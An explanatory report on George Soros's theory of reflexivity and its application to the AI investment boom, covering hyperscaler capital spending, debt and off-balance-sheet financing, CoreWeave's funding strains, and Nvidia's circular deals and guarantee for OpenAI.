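# Reflexivity and the AI investment boom: capital spending, circular deals and bubble warnings, 2023–2025

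## Soros's theory of reflexivity and his model of boom and bust

Reflexivity is the investor George Soros's term for the two-way influence between a situation and what people believe about it. In financial markets, investors read share prices as a measure of how companies are doing, but those prices can also change how the companies do. From 2024 commentators applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They argued that high share prices made it easier for companies to pay for AI data centres, that this spending became sales for chip makers and cloud companies, and that the sales seemed to justify the prices.

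Soros was born in Budapest in 1930 and studied at the London School of Economics, where he chose the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor. In 1973 he founded the Quantum Fund, a hedge fund that made him one of the richest investors of his time. He published his theory of reflexivity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in an essay for a 2013 special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology*.

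### Beliefs and facts

In that essay Soros starts from what he calls fallibility, the idea that people can learn individual facts, but their overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity arises when they act on that view, because their actions change the situation they were trying to understand.

Soros argues that people's thinking has two functions. In the cognitive function, they try to understand the world, so the world shapes their beliefs. In the manipulative function, they try to change the world to their advantage, so their beliefs shape it. The weather doesn't depend on what people think, so anyone can check the statement "It is raining" against it. In *The Soros Lectures*, Soros (2010) contrasts this with the statement "This is a revolutionary moment", which may come true because people hear it and act on it. When that happens,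 the facts are no longer an independent test of the belief.

Negative feedback is corrective. When a company disappoints, investors mark down its shares, and the price ends up nearer to what the business is worth. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, up or down. Soros says this drives beliefs and facts further apart but cannot last, because people eventually notice the gap. Both kinds of feedback operate all the time and mostly cancel out, and he compares the result to water sloshing around in a swimming pool.

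Soros's theory conflicts with the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information and tend towards equilibrium. Soros regards equilibrium as a rare and extreme case of negative feedback.

### The boom-bust model

In Soros's model, a bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about that trend. The boom begins when the two start to reinforce each other. In his simplest example, property, the trend is that credit becomes cheaper and easier to get, and the misconception is lenders' belief that how much they lend doesn't affect the value of the buildings they accept as collateral. In fact, their lending pushes up property values, so borrowers default less often, the loans look safer, and lenders relax their standards further. Lending therefore peaks at the worst moment, and when it reverses, forced sales drag values down.

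Soros draws the typical course as a chart of two lines, share prices and earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares). The stages run in this order:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unrecognised trend | Earnings begin to rise and investors have not yet noticed. |
| Acceleration | Investors notice, and their expectations reinforce the trend. |
| Testing | Earnings or expectations waver. If the trend survives, both emerge stronger. |
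| Conviction | A setback in earnings no longer shakes investors' belief. |
| Widening gap | Expectations run further and further ahead of earnings. |
| Moment of truth | Reality can no longer sustain the expectations, and people recognise the misconception. |
| Twilight | People keep playing although they have stopped believing. |
| Reversal | The trend turns down and prices lose their last support. |
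| Crash | The fall feeds on itself. Later, earnings stabilise and prices recover somewhat. |

Soros illustrates the twilight period with a quote from Chuck Prince, who ran the bank Citigroup before the 2008 crisis: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." In his model, the bust is shorter than the boom because investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell when prices fall.

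Negative feedback or a government can stop the boom-bust process at any stage. In *Financial Markets*, the transcript of a 2009 lecture, Soros (2012) says that a market follows the full pattern only in the rare cases when a bubble overpowers everything else happening at the time.

### The conglomerates of the 1960s

Soros first illustrated the model with the conglomerates of the late 1960s, such as Textron, LTV and Teledyne, which used their highly priced shares to buy one business after another. He gives no figures in the lecture, but the mechanism is easier to follow with invented ones.

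A company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 a share. Investors expect fast growth and pay 30 times earnings, so a share costs $30. The company issues 50 new shares at that price and spends the $1,500 on firms that cost 10 times their earnings. These firms add $150 of annual profit, so the company now earns $250 on 150 shares, or about $1.67 a share. Earnings per share have grown by 67%, even though none of the businesses earns more than it did before.

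What happens to the shareholders depends on the multiple of earnings that investors will pay afterwards.

| | At the time of the issue | Multiple stays at 30 | Multiple falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one share | $30.00 | $50.00 | $16.67 |
| Old shareholders' 100 shares | $3,000 | $5,000 | $1,667 |
| New shareholders' 50 shares | $1,500 | $2,500 | $833 |

If the multiple holds, everybody gains 67%. The accounts also show the growth that investors expected, so paying the high price looks like good judgement. If the multiple falls to 10, everybody loses 44%, but the old shareholders are still better off than if the company had bought nothing. In that case they would own $100 of earnings at 10 times, worth $1,000, and they now have $667 more than that. The new shareholders have lost $667 of the $1,500 they put in. The inflated price improved the fundamentals (the earnings, assets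 and debts behind each share) for the old shareholders at the new shareholders' expense.

The trick also gets harder to repeat because each round requires larger acquisitions. To raise earnings per share by another 67%, the company has to issue 75 shares at $50 and find $3,750 worth of cheap firms. The round after that takes $9,375. A 2008 article in The New York Review of Books describes real conglomerates facing the same problem. They sought larger and larger targets until the financier Saul Steinberg bid for Chemical Bank, provoked the banking establishment and lost. Earnings then collapsed, and the president of one conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told Soros, "I have no audience to play to." Soros also puts the turning point at Steinberg's failed bid, though he remembers the bank as Manufacturers Hanover.

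Some investors, including Soros, knew that much of the growth came from accounting but bought anyway, as long as they expected someone else to pay more. He says he still rushes in when he sees a bubble forming, and that this is not irrational.

### Neighbouring ideas and three questions

Reflexivity requires a share's mispricing to affect the company itself, which Soros says usually happens through borrowing or the sale of new shares. If a company's shares trade at twice their worth but it does not sell any, use their high price to borrow, or buy anything with them, the price can fall back without changing the business. Soros criticises behavioural economists for studying the errors that cause mispricing but not its effects on companies.

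John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest analogy, from 1936, also lacks that step. Keynes compared investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by guessing which faces the other readers will pick as prettiest. Their guesses depend on one another, but their votes don't change the faces in the photographs.

The sociologist Robert Merton came closer with the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that becomes true because people act on it, as when a rumour leads depositors to empty a sound bank. In *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, the economist John Davis (2013) treats this as one of two loops in Soros's scheme. In this loop, people's actions change the world in a way that confirms what they thought they knew. In the other, people learn something from acting that changes what they want to do next. Merton's prophecy comes true, whereas the belief behind a Soros bubble produces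 results that confirm it for a time and then undermine it. Investors' faith in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense if it led them to fund the research that produced AGI.

Anyone who calls a boom reflexive therefore needs to identify a trend, a misconception, and a channel through which prices change fundamentals. Without a trend, the boom is only a fad; without a misconception, it may simply be a good investment; and without a channel, it is ordinary mispricing.

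Soros applies his model to bank lending to countries such as Brazil in the 1970s. The trend was a growth in lending, funded by oil exporters' deposits. Bankers judged each borrower by ratios such as debt to national income and assumed that their own lending did not affect these ratios. New loans improved the ratios, which brought in more loans, until the United States raised interest rates and the boom collapsed in 1982. Soros writes less about the internet boom of the late 1990s, but he says it worked through companies selling new shares at inflated prices. He thinks regulators could have slowed it by freezing new share issues.

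### Objections

Many critics told Soros that he was stating the obvious. He agrees that everyone knows biased opinions move prices, but replies that prices then move the fundamentals, and that economists built their theories as if this did not happen. This reply was stronger in 1987 than it is now, because economists have since taken up the idea. In *Reflexivity in Credit Markets*, Greenwood, Hanson and Jin model investors who judge the risk of default from recent defaults. When few firms have defaulted, investors lend on easy terms, which keep weak firms alive for a while, and the low default rate seems to prove the investors right. The model reproduces the calm that often comes before a credit crisis.

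Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the harsher criticism that Soros's account of boom and bust "is not a theory at all". He also doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, the standard tool for cases where two things determine each other. That criticism has substance. Soros argues that the outcome becomes uncertain when beliefs depend on facts and facts on beliefs, but mutual dependence alone does not have that effect. Suppose each $1 rise in a company's share price adds k dollars to the value of the business, by making it cheaper to raise money, and investors then add those k dollars to the price. An initial rise of $1 grows to 1 + k + k² + … dollars. If k is one half, the total rise levels off at $2. It grows without limit only if k is 1 or more. Two-way influence can therefore enlarge a rise in prices without producing a bubble. The outcome depends heavily on the strength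 of the feedback, which Soros offers no way to measure.

Soros uses the word "reflexivity" loosely. A review of his book *The Age of Fallibility* in The New York Review of Books says he applies it to the paradoxes of predicting one's own behaviour, to the way people influence each other in public, and to shifts in the mood of crowds. *Reflexivity, Business Cycles, and the New Economy* notes that he uses it both for the feedback loop and for the boom and bust that sometimes results. Soros concedes that his approach is "still very rudimentary". He argues that nobody can find timeless laws for a subject that changes with what people think about it, so economists should not hold him to the standards of physics. The reviewer accepts this argument. However, if the theory is excused from making precise predictions, events that seem to fit it are only weak evidence for it.

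The main objection to applying the model to a boom still under way is that its stages can be identified only afterwards, so saying that a market has reached "twilight" is a forecast. A test that the boom will survive looks, while it is happening, just like the start of the crash. Soros admits that his model cannot tell them apart, and he himself wrongly expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 to bring down global capitalism. In *Anatomy of Crisis*, Soros (2010) calls the turning point "inherently unpredictable" and says that his hypothesis helps only to identify which circumstances matter. He maintains that the order of the stages is predictable even if their length is not. But he also allows that any boom may stop early, so a boom that never crashes does not count as evidence against his model.

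### Later additions

Soros says little about how so many people come to share the same misconception. Bronk (2014), in *Reflexivity unpacked*, regards this as the main gap in the theory. When nobody can know the future, investors lean on common stories and mental models, which they pick up from colleagues, persuasive or powerful people, and talk of "best practice". Bronk argues that markets become unstable when too few people think differently enough to spot what does not fit the shared view.

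Davis (2020) returned to the subject in *Belief reversals as phase transitions and economic fragility* to ask why opinion turns so suddenly. According to Davis, people tend to expect negative feedback, in which excesses correct themselves, so they misread a boom that is feeding on itself. When they see the mistake, they change their minds abruptly. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* describes a different mechanism, in which traders either bet on a return to fundamental value or follow the trend, depending on which has recently done better. Real good news starts the rise, and traders who switch to trend-following enlarge it.

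In a June 2026 experiment, *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) tested whether knowing the theory helps a forecaster. Three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) predicted whether the S&P 500 index of large American companies would rise or fall in the next month. The test covered 144 months, from 1996–2001 and 2004–2009. Park removed the dates, rescaled the prices and called the series an "equity market index" so that the models could not look up what happened, although they might still have recognised the shape of a famous bubble. Every prompt defined the stages of boom and bust. The simplest added only prices, the next added earnings, a third explained reflexivity, and the fullest also explained how it works at each stage.

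| Model | History shown | Correct, prices only | Correct, full theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 months | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | 60 months | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 months | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 months | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 months | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 months | 54.9% | 59.0% |

These differences are small. GPT-5's best improvement was nine more correct months out of 144, which could easily be luck, and with a shorter history, explaining reflexivity made its forecasts worse. Park also calculated the risk-adjusted returns from holding shares or cash as the models advised. Around the 2008 crisis, following GPT-5's advice when it was given five years of history and the explanation of reflexivity did far better than simply holding the index. In the dot-com years, no model beat the index with any prompt. Models given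 the explanation tended to correctly identify shares as overpriced, but their forecasts turned pessimistic too soon, while prices kept rising.

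## Data-centre spending and the money behind it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The claim that AI capex is reflexive has four premises:

1. Demand for AI is real and growing.
2. Investors take spending on data centres as proof of future profit, so they bid up the shares of companies that spend.
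3. High share prices and cheap credit pay for more spending.
4. The spending appears as growth in suppliers' sales and in the national economy, which seems to prove the investors right.

In February 2024 a reader wrote to the American investment adviser Lance Roberts that AI investment was "feeding on itself just as the internet and fiber did in 1999". In Real Investment Advice's *"Theory Of Reflexivity" And Does It Matter?*, Roberts agreed that the two periods looked similar, but pointed out that the AI companies had revenue and earnings, which many dot-coms lacked. In *HYPErscalers* (2025), Justin Thomson of the asset manager T. Rowe Price saw a feedback loop in the market's excited reaction to large AI deals. He warned that tech companies had so far paid with their own cash and with equity, but were now entering "the credit phase".

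The Australian advisory firm Vincents gives the fullest account of the boom as a reflexive loop, in an undated article. It identifies the real trend as the progress in generative AI that began with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the misconception as the belief that spending on infrastructure automatically brings in proportionate revenue. High valuations make it cheaper for companies to raise money by selling shares and bonds. The rush to buy chips then creates a shortage that looks like insatiable demand. The firm expects the loop to reverse eventually, with lower valuations reducing spending, spare capacity forcing price cuts, and falling revenue lowering valuations again. Vincents also cites JPMorgan's estimate that AI capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

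One of Vincents's calculations is weaker than it looks, because it compares spending on data centres, which earn money for more than one year, with a single year of revenue growth. Amazon did best among the big spenders in 2025, with 60 cents of revenue growth for every $1 of capex, and Vincents counts the other 40 cents as a loss. Vincents also estimates that each $1 brought between 20 and 57 cents of growth in annual profit before interest, tax and depreciation. If all of that growth came from the capex and lasted, the companies would recover their money in two to five years. Vincents accepts that later years may repay the spending, but doubts that the chips will last long enough.

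### How much the companies spend

Published totals for capital spending by hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) cover different sets of companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $150 billion in 2023, according to their accounts. *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”* (龙, 2026), an October 2026 article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, includes Apple in its totals for 2024 and 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the same four companies' guidance for 2026, without Apple. The 2027 figure is a forecast from the data service Visible Alpha, reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), which doesn't name the companies the forecast covers.

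| Year | Capex | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | roughly $150 billion | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta |
| 2024 | about $227 billion | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Apple |
| 2025 | $391 billion | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Apple |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (guidance) | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion (forecast) | not named |

Methods differ too. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion in 2024 for four companies, more than the Wallstreetcn total for five, probably because Fitzgerald includes equipment that companies pay for through finance leases. None of these totals covers only AI spending. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending.

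That quarter's results, reported by Fitzgerald and by 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, also show how little cash was left after capex. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in (its operating cash flow) minus capex.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Cloud revenue, year on year | Capex guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | +39% | about $220 billion |
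| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | +103% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | +48% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | no comparable cloud business | $135–145 billion |

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars.

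Growth in cloud revenue supports the first premise, although some of Alphabet's growth came from selling its own AI chips. Microsoft spent less than planned only because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

The second premise seemed more plausible in 2025 than by late 2026. Vincents wrote that the stock market rewarded spending "lavishly". In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, their largest one-day fall, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Weak advertising revenue contributed, but investors also worried about cash, and they responded well to Microsoft's positive free cash flow.

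### From the companies' own cash to other people's money

Soros's model needs the third premise, that share prices affect how much companies build, but this link was weak until 2025. Vincents estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were putting about 70% of their operating cash flow into AI infrastructure that year. A company that spends its own cash can keep building when its shares fall. The investor Citrini, in an October 2026 podcast interview described in the 龙 article, says this supported the AI boom for three years because the hyperscalers kept buying even when investors were frightened. Citrini believes this support has gone because almost every additional dollar now comes from selling shares or borrowing, so investors decide how much gets built.

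In July, the Reuters journalists Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) measured this shift in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, using analysts' forecasts for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The forecasts had the five companies' annual operating cash flow growing by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their annual capex by about $534 billion, or $1.57 of added capex for every added $1 of operating cash flow.

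If outside funding became unavailable and the companies put all the added cash into capex, annual capex could rise by $340 billion instead of $534 billion, an increase about 36% smaller. Spending would still be far above its 2025 level.

This estimate could be too high, because it assumes the companies don't draw on their existing free cash flow. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $209 billion of it in the year to September 2025. That would have covered the whole $194 billion if they had been willing to give up dividends and share buybacks.

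It could also be too low, because investors who stopped funding data centres would probably stop funding their customers too. In December 2026 S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data firm, examined $2.5 trillion of contracted future revenue at Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. About 40% of it was due from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If they could not raise funds, the forecast $340 billion of extra cash might not arrive.

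The four companies' free cash flow also fell, to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. That month, the London firm Arete Research expected capex to take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow for 2026 (Saxena, 2026). By December, the forecasts that S&P collected for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle showed capex exceeding operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. After the October results, analysts raised their capex forecasts for those three years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

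Citrini's claim is therefore roughly right about additional spending but not about total spending, most of which the five companies still fund from their own businesses. Analysts expect the companies' net debt (what they owe minus the cash they hold) to reach $311 billion in fiscal 2027, while S&P forecasts capex of $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030.

But net debt does not show everything they have promised to pay. In October 2025 Meta and the lender Blue Owl set up a $27 billion joint venture to build the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. According to 凤凰网's *现金奶牛变负债大户* (2026), the venture owns the building and Meta rents it on four-year leases, which are short enough that rating agencies don't count them as long-term debt. The same article cites a Financial Times estimate that Meta, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets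 through such vehicles. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings warned in October that hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than is public, as EconoTimes reported in *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*.

These commitments make it harder for companies to cut spending quickly when their shares fall, which slows any reversal. They also leave companies with bills to pay if demand is lower than expected.

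### CoreWeave and Meta in autumn 2026

CoreWeave buys Nvidia's AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents out their computing power. It sold bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*. Bond yields rise when prices fall, and they indicate what new borrowing would cost. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier, as Reuters reported in *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% in one day.

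Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that in November CoreWeave said its parent company would not issue more unsecured debt, which has no assets pledged behind it, through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave still raised its 2026 capex guidance from $35–39 billion to $37–39 billion, which suggests that investors' mood did not directly control its spending. It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and was arranging a loan backed by customer contracts at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its riskier bonds paid.

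The fall in CoreWeave's bonds therefore changed its sources of funding before it changed its spending. Much of the 2026 spending was probably committed already, so the 2027 budget will be a better test of whether the fall affects spending. CoreWeave depends on lenders in a way that Microsoft does not. Its third-quarter revenue rose 168%, to $3.66 billion, but its operating income was only $207 million, well short of its $846 million in interest costs.

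Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Investors were still willing to lend. Meta's first bond sale in euros, in November, attracted €53 billion of orders for €9 billion of bonds (Rijo, 2026, *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*). But on the 30-year portion of a dollar sale that month, Meta initially offered about 2.5 percentage points more than US government bonds paid, a large premium for such a profitable company.

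Meta also told shareholders in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes). If Meta raised much of that by selling shares, its share price would affect the business directly. To raise $100 billion, a company must issue 200 million shares at $500 each but 400 million at $250, which dilutes existing shareholders more. Soros described the same link between share price and business in the conglomerates, and the hyperscalers have only begun to raise money this way. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) lists new shares alongside record bonds and off-balance-sheet deals among the ways Meta, Alphabet and Amazon now fund AI.

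### Fear of falling behind

High spending may have a simpler explanation. In a report summarised in the 龙 article, the investment firm Cornell Capital Group describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two companies would each earn $50 billion if both held back and $20 billion if both spent heavily. If only one spends, it earns $80 billion and the other earns nothing. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and each ends up with $20 billion instead of $50 billion.

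The companies may know that they are overbuilding and still think that stopping alone would be worse, so this account doesn't depend on a misconception or on high share prices. The analyst Amin Mrini adds that data centres, power contracts and specialised chips have to be ordered years ahead, so a company that waits for proof of demand will be too late. However, the dilemma exists only if the companies would be better off all holding back. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and if that happens, its spending may simply be a good investment.

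Vincents treats the fear of falling behind as part of the reflexive loop, but reflexivity and rivalry lead to different predictions. If spending is reflexive, a company should cut back when its funding becomes expensive, even if its rivals don't. If rivalry drives spending, the company should keep up for as long as it can find the money, and slow down once its rivals do, even if its own funding is still cheap. The most useful evidence would come from a funding shock that hits only some companies. If CoreWeave and Oracle cut their plans for 2027 while Microsoft kept building, that would point to funding. If one large company cut back and well-funded rivals quickly followed, that would point to rivalry.

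So far the hyperscalers' behaviour fits rivalry better. Over the year to July 2026, all of the five companies in the Reuters analysis except Alphabet did worse than the S&P 500. Yet between January and July, analysts raised their forecast for the five companies' 2026 capex from about $485 billion to around $730 billion. Oracle still planned to raise $45–50 billion to build more, even though its shares had lost 36% since the start of the year and its capex had reached 174% of its operating cash flow. Spending plans were clearly not following share prices. But Oracle could keep building only because investors were willing to fund it, so rivalry may explain why companies want to spend, while funding limits how much they can. The headline of Hoffman (2026), *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*, combines both ideas.

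### The telecom build-out of 1996–2002

After the United States opened its telephone markets to competition in 1996, telecom companies built networks far ahead of demand. Cornell Capital Group says more than $500 billion went into fibre-optic cable and wireless networks, most of it borrowed. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent some of the money. By 2002 more than 23 major telecom companies had filed for bankruptcy, about $2 trillion of market value had disappeared, and less than 5% of the fibre was in use. Internet traffic did increase, but too late for many of the people who had paid for the cables. The cheap capacity left behind later helped Netflix, YouTube and cloud computing to grow.

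The largest AI spenders are much richer than the telecom companies of 2000 were. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large businesses that would keep earning money even if AI disappointed. CoreWeave, whose interest costs are four times its operating income, looks more like those telecom companies, and Oracle is becoming more like them.

AI companies are also using their capacity now, whereas most of the fibre lay idle. That could change, because a shortage can become a surplus when capacity grows this fast, and Thomson notes that AI developers are also trying to use less computing power for each task. Citrini cites Anthropic data suggesting that when a task becomes 10% cheaper, people use AI for it only about 3% more, so total spending on the task would fall by about 7%. But that estimate covers only the effect of price, and better models also bring in new uses. Cloud revenue in late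 2026 was growing too fast for falling prices to be the only influence on spending.

AI compares worse on how long its assets last. Fibre laid in 1999 could still carry traffic ten years later, but AI chips lose value as faster ones replace them. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. On capex of $51.4 billion, that is roughly $33 billion, or about $5.6 billion a year in depreciation, the yearly cost that a company records as its assets wear out. If the equipment lasted only three years, depreciation on that one quarter's purchases would be about $11 billion a year.

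Short-lived chips would shorten a glut, since companies could let the surplus wear out without replacing it. But they would also leave less for anyone who bought the assets cheaply after a crash. The data centres themselves, which account for the other 35% of Alphabet's spending, would last longest. Alphabet expects them to last between seven and 40 years.

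## Circular deals between chip makers, cloud companies and OpenAI

Some of the money for AI data centres comes from the companies that supply their equipment. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that buys its products. Vendor financing, the older and broader term, is common in many industries. These deals matter for reflexivity because investors may read the resulting sales as proof of independent demand even though the supplier helped pay for them.

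| Form | What the supplier gives | What it loses if the customer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equity investment | Cash, in return for the customer's shares | The value of those shares |
| Warrant | A right to buy the supplier's own shares cheaply | Future sales, but no cash |
| Loan or lease | Credit, or equipment the customer pays for over time | The unpaid debt, or the fall in the equipment's value |
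| Guarantee | A promise to pay if the customer doesn't | The unpaid bills, up to any cap |

Round-tripping is a fraud that can look like these deals from outside, but neither side wants what it buys. If two companies each buy $50 million of services from the other, both report $50 million of extra sales, though neither is any richer. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Global Crossing, a fibre-optic company that went bankrupt after the dot-com boom and whose executives paid large legal settlements.

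OpenAI and the other AI customers use the chips they buy. The deal closest to round-tripping is Nvidia's with Lambda, a small cloud company. Lambda bought Nvidia chips with money borrowed against the chips, and Nvidia then agreed to rent about 10,000 of them back for $1.3 billion over four years. This was an ordinary purchase if Nvidia needed the computing power, and a subsidy to a customer if it didn't.

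### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, which set out a plan without binding them to it. Nvidia would buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares in stages, as OpenAI brought 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. (The industry measures AI data centres by the electric power they draw.)

Kahn cites a New Street Research estimate that every $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. If OpenAI spent all of a $10 billion stage of the investment on chips, it would still need $25 billion for the rest of them. Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50–60 billion, so OpenAI would also need $15–25 billion for the building, power and other equipment.

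Nvidia would profit from this. At a profit margin of 75%, $35 billion worth of chips costs it about $9 billion to make. After paying $10 billion for the shares, it would have about $16 billion left, before its other costs, and would also own part of OpenAI. Nvidia would have the same cash if it instead sold the chips at a 29% discount, but it would report $25 billion of sales rather than $35 billion. Investors who value Nvidia on its sales would therefore value the two arrangements differently.

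Nvidia replied that OpenAI would not use the investment to buy Nvidia products directly. The investment could still help OpenAI buy them indirectly, because money is interchangeable. If OpenAI spends Nvidia's $10 billion on salaries and electricity, it has $10 billion more of its own money to spend on chips.

Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the announcement (Fortune, 2025). The company was worth a little over $4 trillion, so the rise added about $170 billion, more than the maximum it might invest. However, Nvidia planned to invest cash from its own business, so it did not need a high share price. The deal had a stronger effect on borrowing costs. Kahn reports that start-ups building data centres had paid interest of up to 15%, against 6–9% for a company like Microsoft, and that Nvidia's backing let OpenAI and CoreWeave borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport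 Global Securities, compared this to asking your parents to co-sign a mortgage. On the missing $25 billion, a fall from 15% to 9% would save $1.5 billion a year.

In 2025 Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave and had agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell, but this support didn't stop CoreWeave's bonds from falling in price until they yielded about 15% in October 2026. CoreWeave had bought about $7.5 billion of chips, while Nvidia's stake was worth about $3 billion. Most of the money for the chips must therefore have come from other sources, even if, as Kahn says, all the money Nvidia invested in CoreWeave had come back to it as revenue.

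The $100 billion plan never became a contract. Nvidia warned in its November 2025 quarterly report, quoted by Newsio (2025), that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI, and the deal was still unsigned in December. In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had been "never a commitment". Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares, less than a third of the planned amount. Investors had added about $170 billion to Nvidia's value in response to the original plan.

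### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia then took on a larger risk by supporting a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which it announced in August 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The site will use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8 and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

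Nvidia disclosed the terms of its guarantee in a securities filing, which the news site State of AI analysed in *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). If OpenAI stops paying rent, Nvidia must make up the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new tenant or buyer will pay, up to a total of $105 billion. The obligation starts only when the leases do, from 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays. In effect, OpenAI is relying on Nvidia's credit until its own is good enough, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

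Huang denied that this was circular financing, arguing that "OpenAI will pay the lease." State of AI replies that the issue is whose credit allows SB Energy to borrow and build. OpenAI has also promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payout, but it would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent. The promise could be worth something if OpenAI missed payments and later recovered, but it would be worth little if OpenAI went bankrupt.

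Nvidia expects it could find another tenant, since many companies use its chips. State of AI points out that the guarantee would come due when this would be hardest. If OpenAI had failed, other AI companies would probably be cutting back too, and few would want a 20-year lease on 4.25 gigawatts in rural Ohio. But Huang expects each generation of chips at the site to bring in $150–200 billion. At a 75% margin, one generation would earn Nvidia more than the full $105 billion, as long as somebody had paid for the chips before the rent stopped.

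In July 2026, newspapers reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion. Its shares fell 4.5% that morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default rose by the most since that insurance began trading actively the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so the fall cut its market value by about $225 billion, nearly as much as the reported guarantee.

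In September 2025 investors rewarded Nvidia for promising money to a customer, but ten months later they punished it for doing so. On 14 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion after investors raised concerns, and three days later it settled at $105 billion. If the concerns caused the cut, this looks like negative feedback, because the market changed a company's obligations in a way that reduced the excess.

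If the original $250 billion was for all 8 gigawatts, though, about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction came from covering less of the site. The original rate would have been about $31 billion per gigawatt, or $133 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts in the final deal, which worked out at about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia kept an option to support the rest of the site later.

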